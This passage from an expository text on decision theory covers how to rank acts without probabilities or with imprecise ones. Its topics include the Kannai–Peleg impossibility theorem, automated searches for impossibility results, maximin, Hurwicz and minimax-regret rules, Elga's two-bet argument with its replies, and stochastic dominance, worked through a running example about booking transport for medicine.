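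The theorem also assumes that every choice has at least one acceptable act, that every act has a worst and a best outcome, and that for every non-empty set of outcomes there is an act with exactly those outcomes. Under these assumptions, a decision criterion satisfies α and β if and only if it ranks acts by a complete ordering of their worst and best outcomes that agrees with the extremes order. An agent may therefore compare acts by their worst outcomes alone, by their best outcomes alone, by their worst outcomes with ties broken by the best, or by a weighted average of the two. A stricter version of β, which makes the first act better whenever all its original outcomes were better, excludes the rules that use only one extreme. Rules that use the median outcome, or treat all the listed outcomes as equally likely, violate α or β.

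Axiom α treats acceptable acts as tied, so anyone who thinks that some acts are incomparable has a reason to reject it. Suppose Ana accepts every act that no other act beats in the extremes order. From her original three acts, she accepts waiting and the bus, but not the post, because the bus beats it. If the bus is cancelled, she accepts both waiting and the post, since neither beats the other. This violates α, which allows only waiting because the post was not acceptable before.

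The argument for firm *a* also depends on the assumption that there is an act for every set of outcomes. It uses an act with possible outcomes {B, C}, which no firm offers Ana, so she has to be willing to rank a purely hypothetical act.

A more general worry is that intermediate outcomes seem to matter. Barbera, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984), in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, derive a similar conclusion from two mild axioms and call it restrictive. The problem is clearest when the agent knows the states. If one act yields 10, 6 and 0 and another yields 10, 2 and 0 in the same three states, the first dominates the second, but the extremes order ranks them as equal. So the conditions behind the order become inconsistent if we strengthen weak dominance to require a strict preference for acts that dominate. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation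 of States of Nature*, concludes that every plausible rule for choice without probabilities depends on how finely we divide the states, which means giving up duplication. That seems right when a list of states is available, but the objection has less force without one, because nobody can say that the 6 would occur in the circumstances where the other act yields 2.

### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

The extremes order cannot rank a sure middling outcome against a set that contains something better and something worse. Voting theorists had a particular reason to want an order that ranks every set against every other. Elections can end in ties, so a voter considering an insincere vote has to compare sets of tied winners without knowing how the tie will be broken.

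In *A note on the extension of an order on a set to the power set*, Kannai and Peleg (1984) showed that two plausible axioms for ranking sets of possible outcomes cannot always be satisfied together.

- Set dominance: adding an outcome that is better than every member of a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than every member makes it worse.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then adding the same new outcome to both never makes Y better than X.

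The first axiom is known as "dominance" or the Gärdenfors principle, after the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. It compares sets of outcomes without referring to states. It is plausible only if the agent does not control which outcome in the set she gets, because if she could choose, adding a worse outcome would do no harm.

The theorem is that if there are at least six outcomes, all ranked from worst to best without ties, no complete and transitive ranking of all their non-empty sets satisfies both axioms.

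The proof starts with a lemma that every set is exactly as good as the set containing just its worst and best members. Number the outcomes from 1, the worst, to 6, the best, and take the set {1, 2, 3}. By set dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}. If we add 3 to both, independence implies that {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. Also by set dominance, {2, 3} is worse than {3}. If we add 1 to both, independence implies that {1, 2, 3} is no better than {1, 3}. The two sets are therefore equally good. For a larger set, we first remove the best member. The remaining set is better than the worst member alone, so adding the best member to both shows that the full set is at least as good as the set of its worst and best members. Removing the worst member instead shows, by the same reasoning, that the full set is no better than that two-member set.

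The main argument compares {2, 5} with the sure outcomes 3 and 4.

1. Suppose {4} were better than {2, 5}. Adding 1 to both, {1, 4} would be at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. By the lemma, {1, 2, 3, 4} would then be at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. This contradicts set dominance, because 5 is better than everything in the smaller set.
2. So {4} is not better than {2, 5}. Since the ranking is complete, {2, 5} is at least as good as {4}. Set dominance makes {4} better than {3}, so {2, 5} is better than {3}.
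3. Adding 6 to both, {2, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 6}. By the lemma, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. This also contradicts set dominance, because 2 is worse than everything in the smaller set.

The conflict arises because adding the same outcome to both sets can make their worst or best outcomes identical. Once 1 is in both sets, only their best outcomes can distinguish them, which favours the set with the 5. Once 6 is in both, only their worst outcomes can distinguish them, which counts against the set with the 2. An agent could avoid both reversals by being indifferent between {2, 5} and a sure outcome between 2 and 5, but there are two such outcomes, 3 and 4, and she can't be indifferent between {2, 5} and each of them because 4 is better than 3. With five outcomes, there would be only one such outcome, and a ranking that satisfies both axioms does exist.

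Kannai and Peleg credit the economist Peter Fishburn with pointing out that the axioms exclude two familiar ways of scoring sets. Adding up positive values violates set dominance, since even a very poor outcome raises the total. Averaging violates independence. The bus averages 6 and waiting averages (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, but adding an outcome worth 1 to both sets changes the averages to 3.5 and about 3.67, which reverses the ranking. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that every other method fails too.

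### A computer search for impossibility theorems

Kannai and Peleg's proof is short, but finding such conflicts by hand is difficult. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, searched for them systematically. Six outcomes have 63 non-empty sets, and there are about 10<sup>97</sup> ways to rank these sets, so a program can't check the rankings one by one. Geist and Endriss instead translated the axioms into a logical formula with 4,005 variables, most of which represent statements like "{2, 5} is at least as good as {4}". A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, took about five seconds to find that this formula can't be true, which means that no ranking satisfies all the axioms.

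That covers exactly six outcomes. To extend such results to larger numbers, Geist and Endriss proved that if a ranking satisfies an axiom of a certain logical form, it still does after outcomes are deleted. All the axioms they used have this form, so if no ranking satisfies them all for six outcomes, none does for seven or more.

A search tested combinations of 20 axioms from the literature, about a million in all, with up to eight outcomes. It took roughly a day and found 312,432 inconsistent combinations. It also produced 84 impossibility theorems that are minimal, meaning that removing any axiom or reducing the number of outcomes restores consistency.

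One of the 84 results from the search contradicts a published theorem. In 2000, Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu claimed that four axioms characterise the rule that ranks sets by their worst member and uses the best to break ties. Ritxar Arlegi noticed in 2003 that the rule violates independence, one of the four axioms. Maly (2022) points out in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that a standard survey repeated the claim in 2004. The search established the stronger result that with four or more outcomes, no transitive relation, complete or incomplete, satisfies all four axioms.

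The other three axioms are simple dominance (a pair of outcomes is better than its worse member alone and worse than its better member alone), uncertainty aversion (a sure outcome is better than a pair with one better and one worse member), and top monotonicity (improving the better member of a pair improves the pair). With outcomes 1 to 4, the contradiction takes only a few steps:

- By uncertainty aversion, {3} is better than {2, 4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 4}.
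- By simple dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}. Adding 4 to both makes {1, 2, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}.
- By top monotonicity, {1, 4} is better than {1, 3}.

So {1, 3} would have to be better than itself. Specialists believed for several years that these axioms were compatible, which is a good reason not to trust intuition about whether individually plausible axioms are consistent with each other.

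### Which axiom to give up

Giving up completeness fits Ana's information best. Kannai and Peleg noted that the extremes order satisfies both of their axioms, and Maly adds that it is the smallest preorder on all the non-empty sets to do so. Every other such preorder agrees with it and adds further comparisons. If someone declines to rank {2, 5} against {4}, the proof fails at its second step. Declining seems reasonable, because the description provides no way to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Economists have recently developed a similar idea for agents with several probability functions. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) ranks one act above another only if it has the higher expected utility in both a worst-case and a best-case scenario.

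But intermediate outcomes still make no difference without completeness, because the lemma doesn't depend on it. Giving it up also does little for a cautious agent, because Geist and Endriss found that set dominance, independence and uncertainty aversion conflict with only four outcomes, even if the relation is incomplete. If independence is strengthened so that adding a shared outcome must preserve a strict preference, three outcomes are enough for a contradiction, because the two halves of the lemma then make {1, 2, 3} both better and worse than {1, 3}.

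An agent who has to rank every act could give up independence instead. Suppose she ranks sets by their worst member and breaks ties by the best. She prefers {3} to {2, 4}, but if 1 is added to both, she prefers {1, 2, 4} to {1, 3}. This reversal is not obviously irrational. Ana might choose a reliable courier over an erratic one, then change her mind on learning that either might lose the box, because the reliable courier no longer protects her from the worst case. The rule still satisfies axiom β, which requires the ranking to stay the same only when every original outcome of one act is at least as good as every original outcome of the other. This is why the rules in the 2010 theorem can be complete without contradicting Kannai and Peleg's result.

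In the computer search, 83 of the 84 impossibilities involve some form of independence, which is some evidence that independence is to blame. The exception is the trivial conflict between uncertainty aversion and its opposite. However, six of the 20 axioms were versions of independence, so the search was likely to find many conflicts involving it anyway.

Giving up set dominance is harder to defend. Ranking sets by their worst member alone is complete and satisfies independence, but it makes a delivery that arrives either this morning or in two days no better than one that certainly takes two days. One can instead weaken transitivity so that it applies to strict preference but not to indifference. Congar and Maniquet show in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* that duplication can then coexist with a strong form of dominance and with Savage's independence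 condition. If the rule must also be unaffected by the scale of the outcomes, only three criteria remain: a protective one, its opposite, and a neutral one that combines them.

An agent might not need to rank every set. Kannai and Peleg's theorem covers all 63 nonempty sets that can be formed from six outcomes, but Ana only has to compare the sets that belong to her available acts. Maly reports that removing just the set of the two worst outcomes is enough to make a complete ranking possible. Removing a set that contains both the best and the worst of the six outcomes would not help, because the proof never uses such a set.

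There is no easy general test for which collections of sets are safe. Even when the ranking of outcomes is fixed, deciding whether a collection has a complete ranking that satisfies both axioms is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Designers of voting systems face a harder version, because they must choose the collection before they know how voters rank the candidates, so it must be safe for every ranking voters might submit. If the ranking of sets may be incomplete, every collection is safe, because the extremes order always satisfies both axioms.

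## Choosing among undominated acts when probabilities are missing or imprecise

An agent who can list the states can at least reject the dominated acts, but several undominated acts usually remain. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, regards choosing among these as the hard part of deciding under uncertainty. Suppose Ana has to book transport now for next month's box of medicine. The road will be dry, snowy or flooded, and it is too early for her to get any probabilities from a forecast.

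| | Dry | Snow | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: train | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *b*: motorbike | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| *c*: van | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The train is best in snow or flood, and the motorbike is best on a dry road. The van beats the train on a dry road and the motorbike in snow. So no act dominates another.

### Five rules without probabilities

Denœux reviews five classical rules for this situation.

- Maximin: choose the act with the best worst outcome.
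- Maximax: choose the act with the best best outcome.
- Hurwicz's rule: give the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1, give the best outcome the remaining weight, and choose the act with the highest total.
- Equal weighting: choose the act with the highest average over the states.
- Minimax regret: choose the act with the smallest maximum regret, where the regret of an act in a state is how far it falls short of the best available act in that state.

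| | Worst | Best | Average | Regret (dry, snow, flood) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: train | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8, 0, 0 | 8 |
| *b*: motorbike | 0 | 12 | 5 | 0, 4, 1 | 4 |
| *c*: van | 2 | 9 | 4.33 | 3, 2, 2 | 3 |

The train is best under maximin, the van under minimax regret, and the motorbike under both maximax and equal weighting. Under Hurwicz's rule, the train scores 4 at every weight α, the motorbike scores 12 − 12α, and the van scores 9 − 7α. The motorbike scores highest when α is below 0.6, the van when α is between 0.6 and 5/7 (about 0.71), and the train when α is above 5/7.

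### Worst cases, best cases and mixtures of the two

Maximin guarantees Ana at least 4. That is valuable if anything less would be a disaster, or if an opponent who wants to hurt her chooses the state. Maximin also requires only ordinal utilities. But the weather is not an opponent, and maximin compares acts only by their worst outcomes. Maximin would still select the train if the motorbike were worth 12,000 on a dry road, or if it yielded 1,000 in two states and 3.9 in the other.

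Maximax has the opposite fault. It would recommend the motorbike even if snow would kill the rider. It makes sense mainly for someone who has little use for anything less than a very good outcome.

Hurwicz's rule allows for attitudes between these extremes, and it gets some support from the theorem that only the worst and best outcomes matter under complete ignorance. But the weight α describes Ana's temperament rather than the road. She may be entitled to her own degree of pessimism when choosing for herself, but it is less clear why the clinic's patients should be subject to it.

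Hurwicz's rule also gives inconsistent advice when information arrives in stages. People often evaluate a plan by working backwards, valuing each later situation first and using those values to assess the earlier one. Expected utility gives the same answer this way as it does when all the outcomes are considered at once. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) shows that Hurwicz's rule does so only when α is 0 or 1.

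In Ana's table, for example, the van scores 4.45 and the motorbike 4.2 when α is 0.65, so she books the van. Now suppose she will learn first whether the road is dry and only later, if it isn't, whether there is snow or a flood. Working backwards, she starts with the case where the road is not dry. There the motorbike yields 0 or 3, which the rule values at 0.35 × 3 = 1.05. She then treats the motorbike as yielding either 12 or 1.05, so it scores 0.35 × 12 + 0.65 × 1.05 = 4.88. The van still scores 4.45 because it yields 2 in both snow and flood. Ana therefore books the motorbike, although the possible outcomes of both acts are the same as before.

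Giang proves that, under some further conditions such as continuity, the only consistent rules for complete ignorance use a fixed benchmark. If all of an act's outcomes are at or above the benchmark, the act is worth its worst outcome. If all are at or below it, the act is worth its best outcome. Any other act is worth exactly the benchmark. Maximin puts the benchmark at the bottom of the scale, and maximax puts it at the top. With a benchmark of 5, the train is worth 4 and the other two acts are worth 5 each. The drawback of consistency here is that Ana has to be indifferent between a motorbike that yields 12, 0 or 3 and a van that yields 9, 2 or 2.

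### Equal weighting

Equal weighting uses every outcome and always ranks an act above any act it dominates. It also passes Giang's consistency test, because it is expected utility with a probability of one third for each state.

Knowing nothing about next month's weather is not evidence that snow is as likely as a dry road, so it does not justify giving each state a probability of one third. The choice would also depend on how Ana divides the states. If she counted light and heavy snow separately, equal weights would favor the train instead of the motorbike. Equal weights are reasonable when the evidence supports each state equally, as with the faces of a die nobody has tampered with. But such evidence would give Ana probabilities, so she would not need a rule for choosing without them.

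### Regret and its dependence on the menu

Minimax regret ranks acts by the most Ana could lose by not knowing the state. If the road is dry, booking the train leaves her 8 worse off than taking the motorbike. The van never leaves her more than 3 worse off than the best act for that state, so she minimizes her maximum regret by choosing it.

Manski favours minimax regret for medical decisions. Suppose the evidence shows only that treatment A saves between 40% and 60% of patients, and treatment B between 30% and 90%. Maximin gives everyone A, because A saves at least 40% and B might save only 30%. But A could save up to 50 percentage points fewer patients than B, while B could save at most 30 points fewer than A. If everyone must get the same treatment, minimax regret therefore selects B.

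A planner who can split the patients does better still. Manski's formula gives B to a share of

$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}$$

where *L* and *U* are the lower and upper bounds for each treatment. Here the share is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the greatest possible loss falls from 30 points to 18.75. Manski's argument for splitting is that it balances two possible errors, too much A and too much B. Maximin still gives everyone A.

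Regret also accounts for the size of a mistake, which conventional statistical tests leave out. Manski notes that tests of new treatments usually allow a 5% probability of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10–20% probability of missing one that is better, regardless of how much each error would harm patients. With regret, the planner multiplies the probability of each error by the loss it would cause. Manski and two colleagues have also applied the rule to climate policy, where several dozen modelling groups produce different forecasts and nobody has established which model is best.

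The main objection is that regret depends on which other acts are available. Suppose a boat owner offers Ana a fourth act, *d*, which yields 14 in a flood and nothing otherwise.

| | Dry | Snow | Flood | Maximum regret without boat | Maximum regret with boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: train | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| *b*: motorbike | 12 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| *c*: van | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| *d*: boat | 0 | 0 | 14 | | 12 |

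The boat raises the best available outcome in a flood from 4 to 14, so regret in a flood becomes 10 for the train, 11 for the motorbike and 12 for the van. This reverses the order of the three original acts, so Ana switches from the van to the train, even though she doesn't book the boat.

Removing an act can have the same kind of effect. If the boat and the train are unavailable, the best outcome in snow is the van's 2, so the motorbike's maximum regret is 2 while the van's is still 3, and Ana prefers the motorbike. But when the train is available, she picks the van, even though the train has the highest regret of the three.

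Denœux considers this a convincing reason to reject the rule, since it violates the axiom that discarding some acts should not change which of the others are acceptable. A defender can reply that the boat changes how much Ana can lose through ignorance. Without the boat, she loses at most 2 by failing to foresee a flood, and with it she could lose as much as 12. This reply is fair if she wants to limit missed opportunities, but less persuasive if she wants to get medicine to the clinic, because the boat doesn't change what the van will deliver. The rule is also easy to manipulate. A railway company could win Ana's booking by paying the boat owner to make an offer.

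According to Manski, when several acts are undominated, nobody can show that one of them is optimal, only that it is reasonable by some criterion. This standard is easy to meet, since at least one of the five rules selects each act in Ana's original table. The only acts that all five rules exclude are dominated ones, and maximin must be applied after those are removed, because it would otherwise rank (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 9) equally.

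### Sets of probabilities

Ana may know something about the road without knowing enough to settle on one probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no relevant statistics or obvious symmetries for estimating the probability that the next object is toothpaste, so 54% seems as arbitrary as 18%. Many philosophers would represent a reasonable opinion here with a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 80%, but Elga disagrees, for reasons explained below.

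Suppose Ana's evidence puts the probability of a dry road, *p*, between 0.2 and 0.6, and makes snow and flood equally likely. The boat is no longer available, but she can hire a truck, *e*, which yields 7 on a dry road and 3 in snow or flood. The motorbike's expected utility is 12*p* + 3(1 − *p*)/2, or 1.5 + 10.5*p*. The other options' expected utilities are calculated in the same way.

| | Expected utility | At *p* = 0.2 | At *p* = 0.6 |
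|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: train (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *b*: motorbike (12, 0, 3) | 1.5 + 10.5*p* | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| *c*: van (9, 2, 2) | 2 + 7*p* | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| *e*: truck (7, 3, 3) | 3 + 4*p* | 3.8 | 5.4 |

If Ana picked a single value of *p*, the train would be best below about 0.238 and the motorbike above it, but her evidence allows values on both sides. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules that use the whole set of values instead.

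**Interval dominance** rejects one act if another act's lowest expected utility is above the first act's highest. The train has the highest minimum, 4, and no act has a maximum below 4, so Ana keeps all four acts.

**Maximality** rejects an act if some other act has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The motorbike's advantage over the van is 3.5*p* − 0.5, which is 0.2 when *p* is 0.2 and rises with *p*, so maximality rejects the van. Every comparison among the other three acts depends on *p*. The train beats the truck only when *p* is below 0.25 and the motorbike only when *p* is below 0.238, and the truck beats the motorbike only when *p* is below 0.231. Ana therefore keeps all three.

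**E-admissibility** keeps an act only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. The truck is at least as good as the train only when *p* is at least 0.25, and at least as good as the motorbike only when *p* is at most 0.231, so it is never best. Ana keeps the train and the motorbike as options.

**Gamma-maximin** selects the act with the highest minimum expected utility, where "gamma" refers to the set of probabilities. The minimums are 4, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.8, so Ana books the train. The optimistic counterpart, gamma-maximax, selects the motorbike.

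Maximality resembles dominance, with the probabilities in the set in place of states. Interval dominance resembles the every-member order on sets of outcomes, since it compares the van at its most favourable value of *p* with the motorbike at its least favourable. But there is only one road, so the same *p* applies to both. Ana knows this and interval dominance ignores it, so maximality seems clearly better when the comparison is feasible.

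The choice between maximality and E-admissibility is harder. Troffaes proves that every E-admissible act is also maximal, so the two rules differ only on acts that are maximal but not E-admissible, like the truck. No single alternative is better than the truck at every value of *p*, which is a reason to keep it, but at each value some alternative is better, which is a reason to drop it. One way to settle the matter is to ask whether Ana can randomize. A lottery with a 40% chance of the motorbike and a 60% chance of the train has an expected utility of 3.84 when *p* is 0.2 and 5.52 when it is 0.6, and is better than the truck throughout the range. If that lottery is one of her options, maximality also rules out the truck.

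Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option, which is convenient, but it can select one such that, at each probability in the set, some other option has a higher expected value. In an example from Troffaes, the chance that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin selects a sure gain of 2.35, yet for any chance in that range, one of the other gambles has an expected value of at least 2.4.

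The rules also respond differently to new information. Suppose Ana learns that *p* is at least 0.3. The motorbike now has the highest expected utility at every remaining value of *p*, so it is the only act that is maximal or E-admissible. Troffaes points out that under maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance, narrowing the set of probabilities can remove acts but never bring back a rejected one. Under Gamma-maximin it can, as when Ana's choice switches from the train to the previously rejected motorbike.

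Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, note that the set of acts a rule returns can be read either as the optimal acts or only as the acts that the agent cannot reject given her information. The second reading fits maximality better, because the three acts that Ana keeps are incomparable rather than tied.

### Elga's two bets

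Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would never have a set of probabilities for a claim instead of a single one, because no acceptable rule says how she should act on a set. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose Sally cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and has a set of probabilities for H that spans 10% to 80%. She knows that she will be offered two bets in quick succession and that her opinion about H will not change between them.

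- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

| Plan | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 |
| Accept B only | 15 | −10 |
| Reject both | 0 | 0 |

Rejecting both bets is dominated by accepting both, so Elga considers it irrational. An agent with one exact probability for H will never reject both, because she rejects A only if that probability is at least 60% and B only if it is at most 40%.

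Taken alone, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, each bet is optional for Sally, so she may reject A and then reject B. She would then end up with nothing, when she could have had a certain $5 by accepting both.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. Sally could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, but she was given a range because her evidence did not support such precision. Alternatively, rejecting bet A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she would accept bet B, but this would make her more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather.

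A more promising idea is that Sally should plan ahead and, having rejected A, must stick to a plan to accept B. Elga compares her with a second Sally who is only ever offered bet B and is rationally permitted to reject it. The two face the same possible gains and losses, have the same beliefs and care about the same things, so Elga argues that rationality can't require one to accept and not the other. If the first Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, he says, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes a similar objection to a rule that condemns the sequence of two rejections without condemning either rejection on its own.

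Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities, accepted that Sally may reject both bets. Elga finds this implausible but offers no argument beyond asking readers to imagine someone doing it. Rejecting both does look foolish, and the table of plans shows why, but Sally never chooses from that table. When she is offered bet B after rejecting A, she chooses between $0 for certain and a gamble, and her evidence doesn't settle which is better.

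### Two replies

Susanna Rinard replies to Elga in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) by treating a set of probabilities as a kind of vagueness. On one approach to vagueness, it is indeterminate whether a borderline case of baldness is bald, because "he is bald" is true on some acceptable ways of making the word precise and false on others. Similarly, Rinard counts an act as determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every probability function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible according to none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

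Rejecting both bets is impermissible at every exact probability for H, so that sequence is determinately impermissible. Rejecting A is permissible at some probabilities but not others, as is rejecting B. If Sally rejects both, she has certainly made a mistake, but it is indeterminate which rejection was the mistake. This preserves Elga's verdict that rejecting both is irrational. It also treats the two Sallys alike, because it is indeterminate for both whether they may reject bet B.

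The theory often leaves it indeterminate what an agent may do. None of Sally's four plans is permissible at every probability in her range, so none is determinately permissible. In Ana's table, the van and the truck are determinately impermissible, but the status of the train and the motorbike is indeterminate, and she still has to book something. According to Karge (2021), the philosopher Seamus Bradley raises a different objection, that some solutions to Elga's problem undermine a central reason for using sets of probabilities. Karge modifies the vagueness approach to meet this objection.

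The other reply is that Sally can use gamma-maximin and look ahead. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out the steps, starting with the second bet.

1. If Sally has accepted A, accepting B gives her $5 for certain, and rejecting B leaves her with a minimum expected value of −$5. She will accept B.
2. If she has rejected A, accepting B has a minimum expected value of −$7.50, and rejecting it gives her $0. She will reject B.
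3. When she is offered A, she is therefore choosing between both bets, worth $5, and neither, worth $0. She accepts A, and then B.

Elga has conceded this point about gamma-maximin. The two Sallys are in different positions, because the one who holds bet A can use bet B to remove her risk. But the reply doesn't help maximality or E-admissibility. Those rules leave bet B optional whether or not Sally accepted bet A, so she cannot predict what she will do.

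Mahtani objects that people with imprecise opinions can't predict their own betting in this way. Suppose you are offered a bet that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if it rains at midday in London on some distant New Year's Day. You might accept on a whim, but you could easily have declined with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani regards this instability as typical of imprecise probabilities, so a reply that assumes it away doesn't address the typical case. The objection is good against gamma-maximin as a description of ordinary people, but less effective against it as advice, because someone who has resolved to follow the rule can work out what it will recommend.

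Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also dispute Elga's conclusion. They argue that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that handles the two bets correctly, but also constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve. So Elga's bets show that choosing one act at a time by maximality can lead to a dominated combination of acts, but not that using sets of probabilities is irrational.

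### A consequentialist who cannot foresee distant effects

Maximality has striking implications for someone who cares about all the consequences of her acts, however remote. Suppose a donor is choosing between giving to a clinic and taking a holiday. The donation would do 5 units more good over the next decade. It would also change who lives, who has children and how the local economy develops, and she has no idea whether these changes would make the following centuries better or worse.

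If she thought good and bad distant effects were equally likely and equally large, they would cancel out in expectation and the 5 units would decide the matter. But she may have specific reasons to expect each kind of effect and no principled way to weigh those reasons against each other. According to *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay on imprecise beliefs, any definite judgment in such a case could be too arbitrary. The alternative it describes is to suspend judgment, which is different from being confident that the two sides balance.

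Suppose the expected difference in distant effects ranges from −100 to 100 across her set of probabilities. The total advantage of the donation then ranges from −95 to 105, so maximality permits both acts. If the donation did 50 units more good than the holiday in the next decade, the range would be −50 to 150 and she could still choose the holiday. The same reasoning would permit an act that did 50 units of harm in the near term. Under maximality, foreseeable benefits settle the choice only when they exceed the largest expected disadvantage in distant effects, or when the distant effects are the same for both acts.

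*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted to a forum for effective altruists, asks people who reject this approach whether they object to imprecise probabilities or to maximality. Changing the rule helps only a little. With only two acts, E-admissibility permits exactly what maximality permits. Minimax regret, applied to expected values, recommends the donation because its maximum regret, the most by which it could turn out worse than the alternative, is 95, compared with 105 for the holiday. But if the lower end of the range were −120 instead of −100, the donation's maximum regret would be 115 and the rule would recommend the holiday. The decision would therefore depend on the limits of her range, and she probably has less evidence about those than about anything else in the problem.

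Others reject imprecise probabilities. In a July 2026 post sharing Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Vasco Grilo agrees with Elga and is therefore unconcerned by a related argument that impartial altruists cannot justify preferring any act to another. If the donor has an exact probability for everything, she always gets an answer. She should donate if the expected difference in distant effects is −4 and take the holiday if it is −6.

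But Elga's argument does not determine which number she should use, and Elga explicitly leaves open that the same evidence may permit several exact probabilities. Two donors with identical evidence could then rationally reach opposite conclusions, one because she settled on −4 and the other because she settled on −6. Each would have a definite preference, but neither could point to anything in the evidence that favoured her number over the other's.

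## Stochastic dominance and outcomes that cannot be ranked

An agent with exact probabilities can, without averaging anything, reject some acts that no other act beats state by state. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) begins with two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble *a* | $4 | $2 |
| Gamble *b* | $1 | $3 |

Neither gamble dominates the other state by state, because *a* pays more on heads and *b* pays more on tails. But we can also compare their chances of paying at least a given amount.

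| Chance of at least | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble *a* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble *b* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Gamble *a* never has the lower chance, and it has the higher chance for $2 and $4. This relation is stochastic dominance. An act *a* stochastically dominates an act *b* if, for every level of value *x*,

$$P(a \ge x) \ge P(b \ge x)$$

and the first probability is strictly higher for at least one level.

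An act that dominates another state by state also dominates it stochastically, if the states in which it does better have nonzero probability. Both relations use only the order of the outcomes. A stochastically dominant act therefore has higher expected utility under every utility function that respects that order, as long as the expected utilities are finite.

The main argument for rejecting stochastically dominated acts turns them into statewise dominated ones. Suppose we swap the payoffs of *a*, so that it pays $2 on heads and $4 on tails. The coin is fair, so the chance of each payoff stays the same, but *a* now pays more than *b* in both states. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that such a swap is always possible if we divide the states finely enough into equally probable ones. So anyone who rejects statewise dominated acts, and who thinks that only the chances of the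 outcomes matter, must also reject stochastically dominated acts. If someone cares which state brings a payoff, perhaps because losing on heads would annoy her more, that annoyance belongs in the description of the outcome.

Few decision theorists dispute this requirement, but it often doesn't settle which act to choose. If Ben takes the valley road with probability 0.7, neither of Ana's acts dominates the other, because waiting gives her the better chance of reaching 10 and the bus gives her the better chance of reaching 6.

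### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney proposes that an act is rationally permissible under uncertainty if and only if no available act stochastically dominates it. He admits that this looks far too permissive. Suppose that one act saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 and another saves 10 lives with probability 0.51. The second is more likely to save anyone, so the first does not dominate it, and the proposal seems to permit choosing it.

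Tarsney is looking for an alternative to maximizing expected value, which can require us to pursue long shots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth's descendants might live the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. If this estimate has even a 1% chance of being right, a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction has a higher expected value than saving a billion people today. Tarsney thinks we may pursue such long shots but need not. Stochastic dominance also handles some comparisons that expected value cannot. For example, a 90% chance of an infinitely good outcome and a 10% chance of the same outcome both have infinite expected value, but the first stochastically dominates the second if both otherwise yield nothing.

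Tarsney argues that the proposal is much stricter than it looks for anyone who cares about the total value in the world. Suppose an act will either save two lives or cause one death, each with probability 0.5, and the alternative is to do nothing. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to bring a gain but also more likely to bring a loss. But the agent also doesn't know how much value the rest of the world contains. Call this background value *W*, measured in lives, and suppose it is independent of her act and of the gamble's outcome.

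Now pick any level *x* for the total. The gamble raises the total to *x* or above if it succeeds and *W* is below *x* by no more than two. It drags the total below *x* if it fails and *W* is at or above *x* by less than one. So it improves the chance of reaching *x* when

$$0.5 \cdot P(x-2 \le W < x) > 0.5 \cdot P(x \le W < x+1)$$

The interval on the left is twice as wide, so the inequality holds at every level if the probability density of *W* never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. When the inequality holds at every level, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

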